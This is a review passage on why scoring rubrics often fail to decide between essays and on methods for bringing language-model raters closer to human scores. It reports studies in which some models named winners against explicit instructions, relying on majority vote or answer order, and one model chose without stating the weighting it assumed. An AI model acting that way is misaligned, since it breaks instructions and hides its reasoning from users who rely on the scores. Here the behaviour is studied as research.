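Essay A is two points ahead of essay B on content and one point behind on each of the other two criteria. If content has a weight of *w*, the others share the remaining 1 − *w*, so A's overall lead is 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1. A wins if content counts for more than a third of the total, loses if it counts for less, and ties if all three criteria are weighted equally, so a rubric that gives no weights offers no reason to prefer either essay.

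Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, provide an exact test for such cases. It considers every weighting that the rubric permits and calculates A's lead under each one. The rubric supports A only if the lead is always positive:

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k) > 0$$

Here W is the set of permitted weightings, w_k is the weight of criterion k, and a_k and b_k are the two essays' scores on it. The rubric supports B only if the largest possible value of the same sum is below zero. In all other cases, the rubric does not determine a winner.

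A rubric can pass this test without giving exact weights. If it gives content at least half the weight, A wins by at least 0.5. If it requires only that content count at least as much as each of the other criteria, content could get as little as a third of the weight, and A's lead could be zero, so A can't lose but might tie. If it requires only that every criterion count for something, a winner has to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. An essay with scores of 5, 4 and 4 would then beat both A and B.

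The test assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "an off-topic essay gets a zero" would need separate treatment.

Missing weights also affect the score of a single essay. Essay A's average could be anywhere between 3 and 5, depending on the weights. A holistic rubric also leaves the rater to choose the weights.

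Weighting the criteria can't account for a quality that the rubric leaves out. Sadler (2009) notes in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection drawn from published lists had more than 50. A work can therefore be brilliant in a way that the rubric doesn't mention, or do well on every criterion and still be mediocre as a whole. Sadler describes university teachers who notice such a mismatch and adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves.

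Sadler concludes that overall judgment is worth reconsidering as an alternative to adding up criterion scores. But the evidence comes from conversations with teachers, so it can't show how often a teacher's overall judgment differs from the total. The argument also depends on a work having a "true" grade, and Sadler admits it's unclear what that could be. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves more than its total may have found a gap in the rubric, or may just like the student's style.

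### Models that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues also tested whether models recognise when a comparison has no winner. They generated pairs of answers to easy questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. An answer could pass or fail each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and inclusion of a required word. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a clear winner and 289 were equal. The other 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer was better on at least one criterion.

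In the main test, the models received a list showing which of two answers was better on each criterion, or that the two were equal, so they didn't have to read the answers. The instructions told them to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria favored different answers, and explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open models, running without reasoning, were correct on every equal pair and every pair with a clear winner. But when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in some cases, from 9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

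To find out how the models were choosing, Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers and asked again. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer both times, always the one that was better on more criteria. These models were evidently using the majority vote that the instructions had ruled out. With pass-or-fail criteria, a majority vote is the same as weighting the criteria equally, which would be a reasonable rule if the rubric had included it.

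The models named 2,233 winners before the answers swapped positions, and a majority vote that held after the swap decided only about a quarter of them. Many of the others depended on the order of the answers. In 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the answer in the same position both times.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem on these abstract lists. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got all the equal pairs and clear winners right, so they weren't deferring every time.

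The task was harder for the smaller models when they had to read the answers and judge the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues showed each one 200 conflicts in both orders, for 400 judgments. Even with reasoning enabled and the rule in the prompt, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of these and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. The much stronger GPT-6.1-sol never named one.

GPT-6.1-sol behaved differently when the prompt didn't specify how to handle conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, although its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of them, it stated no assumption about which criteria mattered more. The output format also differed between the two prompts, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change.

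It's debatable whether picking a winner was a mistake here. A person asked which of two answers is better will normally choose one, and a user who needs a winner has to accept some weighting. But the user should be able to see that weighting, and none of these 119 judgments by GPT-6.1-sol indicated what it was.

### When raters disagree on the criteria

Even GPT-6.1-sol had trouble with more realistic texts. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref, a collection in which four people compare each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For these pairs, all four agreed on the better answer for each criterion, but it wasn't the same answer for all three, so the strict rule allowed no winner. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46.

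Both models followed the rule, but they judged the answers differently from the four people on individual criteria. By the models' own scores, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. A clearer rule for combining the criteria would not have helped, because the models and the people disagreed about the judgments being combined.

People's judgments of the criteria differ too, and Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this without using a model. Each person in MultiPref also chooses an overall winner. The experiment had three steps:

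1. Apply the strict rule to one person's criterion scores, and check whether the result matches that person's overall choice.
2. Replace those criterion scores with the average of the other three people's scores, and apply the same rule.
3. Compare the result with the original person's overall choice again.

In 2,707 comparisons, both versions produced a winner and the person had a clear preference. The person's own criterion scores led to the wrong winner in 16 of these (0.6%), while the other people's averaged scores did so in 780 (28.8%). Using just one other person's scores raised disagreement by about the same amount, so averaging did not cause the increase.

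A rater can therefore apply an agreed rule perfectly and still get more than a quarter of another person's choices wrong. But the 0.6% may make the criteria look more informative than they are. If people choose the overall winner first and then score the criteria to fit, as some of the teachers in Sadler's account do, their scores will almost always match their choice. Some of the 28.8% could then come from disagreement about which answer is better overall, not from separate disagreements about helpfulness or truthfulness.

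### People who have only the rubric

Trained raters can fill gaps in a rubric with what they learned from anchor examples and discussion. A model rating zero-shot is closer to a person given only the rubric.

The evidence on whether rubrics help human raters agree is mixed. According to *A review of rubric use in higher education*, reliability studies tend to find that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. But in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) found that untrained raters disagreed more when they had a rubric.

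The participants were more than 300 students of education or business, and most of the education students were already teaching. Each graded an essay about economic globalisation out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some graded a well-written essay that didn't properly answer the question, and the others graded one that answered every part of the question but contained 20 language errors. The rubric gave only 10 of the 100 points for writing mechanics, such as spelling and grammar.

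| Raters and essay | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Standard deviation without rubric | Standard deviation with rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education, well written | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education, with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business, well written | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business, with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

Scores in all four groups were more spread out with the rubric than without it. The education students also gave the well-written essay a higher average score than the one that answered the question, even though the rubric assigned few points to mechanics.

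Some of this happened because raters didn't follow the rubric, not because the rubric had gaps. The well-written essay cited no sources, but raters gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for support and citations. At least one score on this criterion was 22 out of 15. Rezaei and Lovorn think the raters were influenced by their overall impression of the writing. GPT-3.5 similarly lowered its coherence scores for spelling mistakes.

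The wider spread is harder to interpret. All the raters used the rubric second, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of rereading the essay. Without a rubric, raters may also have stayed close to customary grades such as 75 or 80, which would look like agreement even if their opinions of the essay differed. Each rater graded only one essay, so the experiment can't show whether the rubric helped them rank essays of different quality.

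Rezaei and Lovorn suspect that lack of training was part of the problem, since almost none of the participants had learned to use this rubric. They recommend topic-specific rubrics with sample texts, but they didn't test either remedy. Training may not solve the problem completely. They cite a 1984 study in which superficial features still strongly influenced trained readers, and 1995 research suggesting that the effects of training may not last long. In a 1966 experiment, graders often gave lower scores to essays with language errors even when they had been told to consider only the content.

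### Good enough for its purpose

No rubric can settle every possible case, so it seems fairer to judge one by whether it settles enough of them for its purpose. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) advises that analytic rubrics are often more accurate when the results concern individual students, while holistic ones are easier and cheaper for large population assessments. If a ministry only wants the average score of 10,000 essays, differences in how raters score borderline cases may largely cancel out, provided that raters don't consistently resolve them in the same direction. Those differences matter much more to a student who needs a 4 to pass.

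The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* summarises a 2020 review by Panadero and Jonsson that defends rubrics against several of these objections. Critics argued that teachers need training to use rubrics and that no list of criteria is precise or complete. On training, Panadero and Jonsson reply that much of the criticism lacks empirical support and that some evidence shows untrained teachers using rubrics successfully. Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment supports the critics, but it used only one rubric and two rather artificial essays.

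Pan and colleagues measured how often missing weights matter, using 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots from the HUMAINE collection. The comparisons cover four criteria and an overall winner. The strict rule, which needs no weights, produced a winner in 78% of them and contradicted the person's overall choice less than 1% of the time. Weights could therefore have made a difference in at most 22% of the comparisons, and some of those were ties on every criterion.

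Pan and colleagues then specified that each criterion should count for between 20% and 40% of the total. This settled another 756 comparisons, in all of which three criteria favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other. Where the person had an overall preference, the result contradicted it in 3.9% of cases. When the researchers used a broader set of weightings, which let safety count for up to 55%, 238 of the 756 became undecided again, because safety was the criterion that disagreed with the other three. Someone choosing a chatbot for children could then check those 238 cases.

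Inferring people's weights from their choices worked less well. Using up to four earlier choices from each person in MultiPref, Pan and colleagues could settle 110 more comparisons. There was a clear human preference in 106 of these, and they got 16 of those wrong.

*PReMISE* (2026) takes a similarly practical view. It evaluates a rubric by the scores a particular model gives when using it, and revises the wording if the model gives high scores to responses that people would reject. By this standard, a vague term is acceptable as long as the model interprets it the way its users want.

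Adding detail can make scores more consistent, but it can also narrow what they measure. Some of Rezaei and Lovorn's raters thought the rubric was too broad. Rezaei and Lovorn cite research in which more detailed descriptions made raters considerably more consistent, but they worry that a more specific rubric would leave less room for creativity and critical thinking. In the invented essay rubric, for example, the top level for evidence could require "at least three named sources" instead of "specific, relevant support for every claim". Raters would hardly ever disagree about whether an essay met that requirement, but an essay that carefully analysed one good study would score lower than one that listed three studies its author hadn't understood.

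## What can be added to a rubric to bring scores closer to human raters

If raters disagree because a rubric is vague, the obvious remedy is to clarify its wording. Researchers have also tried more elaborate prompts, comparisons between essays, scored examples and statistical corrections. These remedies require between zero and several hundred human scores.

### Rewriting the clauses that models dispute

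Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested clarification in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their procedure uses disagreement among models to find the unclear parts of a rubric:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality into separate clauses.
2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) apply each clause to a small set of texts, answering pass, fail or not applicable.
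3. A program selects the clauses on which the judges disagree most often, up to half of those for each quality and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the texts that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

The examples carry the models' verdicts, not people's, so the procedure needs no human scores.

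Any rewriting that adds examples might increase agreement, so Han and Kim included a control. The same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. The judges then scored new texts from SummEval's news summaries, HealthBench's medical conversations and USR's chatbot dialogues. Each cell shows Krippendorff's alpha among the judges, followed by their combined agreement with people (Kendall's correlation for SummEval, F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR).

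| Texts | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | 0.577 / 0.501 | 0.646 / 0.494 | 0.572 / 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 / 0.681 | 0.362 / 0.659 | 0.359 / 0.665 |
| USR | 0.659 / 0.730 | 0.685 / 0.735 | 0.678 / 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting other clauses left it about the same. The procedure had evidently found the clauses the judges were reading differently. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any real improvement is probably very small.

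Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on the other two collections. The rewritten HealthBench criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so they could hardly have changed the overall figure. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 minimum that Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect.

The SummEval result makes sense if the disputed clauses had more than one reasonable interpretation. When the editor picks one, the models can agree on it, but the editor can't know which one the human raters had in mind. For instance, if an editor defined "trait" to include passing feelings in the reading question about Rose, the models would agree with each other but move further from the raters. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using the models' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then asking people or consulting the raters' instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

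Clarification might still fix clauses that have only one reading but are easy to misapply. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had failed this criterion but then marked it as met, an error that can be spotted without human scores.

### Finding the evidence before giving a score

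Another remedy that needs no human scores is to have the model check an answer for what the rubric requires before scoring it. This could help when the model would otherwise miss a relevant detail or score the answer on a general impression.

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits scoring into two requests. In the first, the model lists the parts of the answer that matter to the rubric. In the second, it gives a score using that list, the rubric and the original answer. For example, one question asks students to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest two improvements. In the first request, the model records whether the answer has a valid conclusion and lists each improvement. The researchers wrote the template for each list by hand.

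In tests of three models on four ASAP tasks, QWK rose in 9 of the 12 combinations. On essays, it rose from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o and from 0.43 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 70B. The three declines were all on short science and biology answers. On the biology question, which mostly required counting correct items, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.70 to 0.66. An extra step can also introduce errors. In a check on the plastics question, the number of improvements to the experiment's design matched the human count in only 72% of answers.

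Xiong and colleagues got similar gains from a single, longer prompt. They based it on evidence-centred design, a method for planning tests in which the designer specifies what the test should measure, what students must do, and what in their work would count as evidence. Their prompt for the sixth-grade writing test has a part for each of these:

- The student model defines the ability the score describes and tells the model to expect sixth-grade work.
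- The task model explains what the students read and had to write, and what every response should therefore contain.
- The evidence model contains the rubric and rules for using it. For example, a story doesn't need every feature of a level to earn that score.

The prompt also includes instructions to find evidence in the story, match it to a rubric level, and check for other explanations, such as copying or length. GPT-OSS-120B scored 500 stories from each of three grades with this prompt and with the plain one. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for these prompts, including versions with five anchor examples.

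| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Evidence-centred | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Plain, five examples | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Evidence-centred, five examples | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Without any examples, the evidence-centred prompt improved agreement about as much as adding five examples to the plain prompt did. It also slightly improved the ranking of the stories, raising Spearman's correlation by 0.02 to 0.04. But it differed from the plain prompt in so many ways that the experiment can't show which changes helped. Particular instructions, such as allowing for the students' age, may matter more than the design method itself.

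Simply asking for reasoning did not help. When Xiong and colleagues told the model to assess the story's clarity, development, organisation and language before scoring, QWK fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. With this prompt, the model gave about 59% of the stories a 2, compared with 20% for the human raters.

### Comparing essays in pairs

A model can compare two essays without a standard for how good an essay must be to earn a 4. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used such comparisons to score essays without human scores. For each of 5,000 random pairs, they asked a model which essay was better, asked again with the order reversed, and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

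A small neural network then learned to give each essay a score *s* that fitted these comparisons. The network received a numerical summary of each essay's text, and predicted that essay *i* would beat essay *j* with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the researchers stretched the scores so that the lowest-ranked essay got the rubric's lowest possible score and the highest-ranked got its highest. The table compares the resulting QWK with that of direct scoring.

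| Model | ASAP, direct | ASAP, pairs | TOEFL, direct | TOEFL, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.429 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.315 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.426 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.645 |

The gains are large, but the TOEFL figures for direct scoring are suspiciously low. Yoshida had four models, including GPT-4o mini, score TOEFL essays directly and got a QWK of around 0.6. Shibata and Miyamura used a rubric from a different English test and different cut-offs between low, medium and high, which may have put many essays in the wrong category. They also tested an existing method that scores several qualities separately and combines the scores. It reached 0.53 on TOEFL with GPT-4o, and with Mistral 7B it did better than the pairwise method.

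Pairwise scoring should remove most of the error that comes from a model scoring too harshly or using only the middle of the scale, because the final scores don't depend on the numbers it would have given. It can also average out some mistaken comparisons. When the order of the two essays was swapped, GPT-4o changed its choice on about 10% of the ASAP pairs and Mistral 7B on 43%, yet their final QWK values were quite close.

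The stretching step is the weak point. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that it needs essays that cover the whole range of scores. If a teacher has 30 essays that all deserve a 3 or a 4, the method will still give the worst a 1 and the best a 5. Stretching doesn't change the ranking, so the method is better for finding the weakest essays in a class than for deciding which ones pass.

Averaging scores from a normal and a reversed scale also needs no human scores, but Kim and colleagues found it little better than scoring twice.

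### A handful of scored examples

A prompt with even one scored example is no longer zero-shot, but collecting five scores takes little work. How the prompt presents the examples seems to matter a great deal. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, adding five examples raised QWK by between 0.06 and 0.07 with the plain prompt and by between 0.12 and 0.18 with the evidence-centred prompt. The plain prompt gave only a score with each example, while the evidence-centred prompt also gave an analysis of which features in the story justified that score, so the model did not have to infer the reason.

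Ranking improved as well as strictness. In eighth grade, for example, Spearman's correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Xiong and colleagues didn't test the plain prompt with the explained examples, so the explanations and the rest of the prompt may both have contributed. Huynh and colleagues also found that examples with added context improved GPT-4o's ranking of essays but did little to improve Llama's.

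*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* reports a much larger difference. GPT-4o scored middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, examples, human oversight and a check on the consistency of its answers, it reached a kappa between 0.731 and 0.754 across three batches. Without the context in the prompts or the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051.

That is no better than chance and much worse than most zero-shot results, so something more specific than a lack of examples may have gone wrong. The researchers changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't show how much each one contributed. If the human overseers corrected the model's interpretation between batches, their corrections also account for part of the high figures.

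### Adding a constant to every score

Ten to a hundred human scores are enough to correct the model's average error without changing the prompt. The user calculates how far the model scores above or below the human raters on average, then lowers or raises every model score by that amount. For the harsh model from the first section, adding one point to each score raises exact agreement from 0% to 100% and QWK from 0.68 to 1.

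The same correction can't help the jumbled model, which had the right average but put several essays in the wrong order. The average squared difference between the model's scores and the human scores has two parts:

$$\text{average squared gap} = \text{offset}^2 + \text{variance of the gaps}$$

The harsh model has an offset of −1 and every gap is the same, so its total is 1 + 0. The jumbled model's total is 0 + 0.6. Adding a constant to the scores changes only the first part of the total, which is already zero for the jumbled model, so any constant would make its scores worse. If a model gives a weak essay a 4 and a strong one a 3, the weak essay will still score higher after the same number is added to both.

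In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), several models scored essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Before any correction, the models' typical error (the square root of the average squared gap between model and human scores) was 191 points. An offset based on 10 essays reduced it to 167, and one based on 100 essays reduced it to 160.

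Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays, but the remaining error was still large. It was only slightly below the error of about 180 that would result from giving every essay the average human score. Stretching or compressing the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154. Matching the whole distribution of scores produced a larger error, 178, because small samples contained too little information to fit such a flexible correction.

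Even a crude correction can matter when there is a pass mark. On ASAP Task 1, the same study set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and used the second human rater as the reference. Essays that the median uncorrected model failed but the second rater passed made up 66% of all essays, compared with only 4% for the first human rater.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that 100 reference scores were enough to reduce an average offset of 0.71 points to within 0.08 of zero. Those scores came from GPT-4, so the experiment shows that the calculation works with a modest sample, but not how closely the corrected scores match human ratings.

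### Revising the rubric against human scores

With a few hundred human scores, a researcher can search for wording that brings a particular model's scores closer to the human ones. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used 200 scored essays, half for finding mistakes and half for choosing between rubrics. The model scores ten essays and explains each score. The researchers then give it the human scores alongside its own, and it writes a new rubric. If the new rubric produces better agreement with the human scores, measured by QWK, on the second hundred essays, it replaces the old one. The researchers repeated this process ten times.

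Revision improved agreement for four of the five models on ASAP Task 1 but only two on TOEFL. The largest gains were 0.47 and 0.19, respectively. The table shows how the starting rubric affected the results.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, original | ASAP, revised | TOEFL, original | TOEFL, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
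| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The one-sentence rubric contained only an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 6 based on its content. After revision, it gave the best results on both collections. The revised rubrics contained explicit rules for when to give a particular score, which may put some of the raters' conventions into words.

It's unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgment. Because the procedure chooses the rubric with the highest QWK, it can choose a revision that merely raises the scores of a model that grades too low. Harada and colleagues could have used the same 200 essays to estimate a constant to add to the model's scores, but they compared the revised rubrics only with the originals.

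The final prompt may contain no scored essays, so scoring with it can look zero-shot even though human scores shaped every revision of the rubric. If the revised rules differ from the official ones, a model that follows them perfectly may also be applying the raters' habits instead of the school's published standard.

### Fixing the criteria and matching the human scale

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a three-stage system called RULERS, which also uses 200 human scores.

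1. **Fixing the criteria.** A model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under a few qualities, with rules for the evidence each item needs. The system saves this checklist and uses it unchanged for every essay.
2. **Requiring evidence.** The model marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and supports its judgments with quotations where possible. A program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence the model cites.
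3. **Matching the human scores.** A statistical model learns to predict human scores from the results. The system then adjusts its predictions so that they have about the same distribution as the human scores.

Suppose organisation has five items and an essay gets marks of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. That is 6 out of a possible 10, or 60%. The organisation score is therefore 60% of the way up a scale from 1 to 6, which is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

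In a worked example, a student argues that readers should join the Seagoing Cowboys programme. The model gives the essay 4 for its claim, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. The last stage turns these and some other measurements into an overall 4, the same as the human score. The quotation check confirms only that the student wrote the quoted words, so the model could still quote a real sentence that doesn't support its verdict.

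The table gives GPT-4o mini's QWK on two essay collections, a set of summaries (SummHF), and a set of short texts written from data (WebNLG). It also shows the effect of removing each part.

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF | WebNLG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Direct scoring, matched to human scores | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
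| Without a fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Without required evidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Without matching the distribution | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Each part seems to help, but on ASAP 2.0, removing one causes a loss no larger than the reduced version's standard error. The version without the last adjustment still uses the 200 human scores to predict scores, so the table doesn't show how well the checklist and evidence would work without any human scores.

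Hong and colleagues argue that matching alone can't explain the gains, because direct scoring with the same matching did worse. That comparison isn't quite fair, since direct scoring gave the statistical model only one score per essay, while RULERS gave it the scores for each quality, measures of confidence and, in the worked example, the essay's length.

Essay length could matter a lot, since Kucia and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.71 with the human scores on ASAP 2.0. By Uto's approximation, a program that ranked the essays by length alone and then matched the average and spread of the human scores would have a QWK of about 0.7. RULERS achieved almost exactly that. All four models that Hong and colleagues tested ended up between 0.68 and 0.72, even though Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.20. RULERS may well measure more than length, but showing this would require comparing it with direct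 scoring plus length.

The last stage combines several measurements, so it can move one essay above another and correct some mistakes in the ranking, which a constant adjustment can't do. Some of those corrections may come from features that predict human scores but aren't part of the rubric.

A user with even more human scores can train the model on them. In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, a trained Llama 3.1 8B scored student essays better than GPT-5, whether or not GPT-5 was given examples. This method is much closer to older scoring software than to zero-shot rating.

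### What to test before relying on the scores

Every remedy needs to be tested on human-scored work that wasn't used to choose or fit it. A school with 200 scored essays might use 100 to set a correction or revise the rubric, and keep the other 100 for a single final test. If it tries ten rubrics on the same essays and keeps the best, that rubric's result will be partly luck. Published results are a poor substitute because agreement can be specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, as stated in the full title of *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026).

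The sample should come from the same task and kind of student as the essays the model will score, and include the full range of quality. Two people should score at least some of the essays independently, so that the user can compare how well the model agrees with a person to how well the two people agree with each other. The user should look at the offset and the correlation separately, as well as QWK. If the offset is large but the correlation is high, the user can apply a simple correction. If the correlation is low, the user needs a different prompt, better examples or another model.

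A small sample can reveal a serious offset between model and human scores, and Kucia and colleagues often needed only five essays to find one. Measuring how well the model's ranking matches the human ranking takes more essays. If the correlation in a sample of 30 essays is 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.45 to 0.85. With 100 essays, the range narrows to between 0.58 and 0.79.

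Other useful checks are whether the model does better than essay length alone and whether its errors are larger for particular groups, such as English learners. The overall offset can be zero even when scores are too high for one group and too low for another. If there is a pass mark, the most important figure may be how many students the model would wrongly pass or fail.

The test essays are worth keeping because a new version of the model may score differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on the same Brazilian essays. Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation. A school that switched versions between two years could have mistaken this for a large decline in its students' writing. A new correction based on 100 essays removed the difference on average, and would usually leave an error of no more than 13 points.
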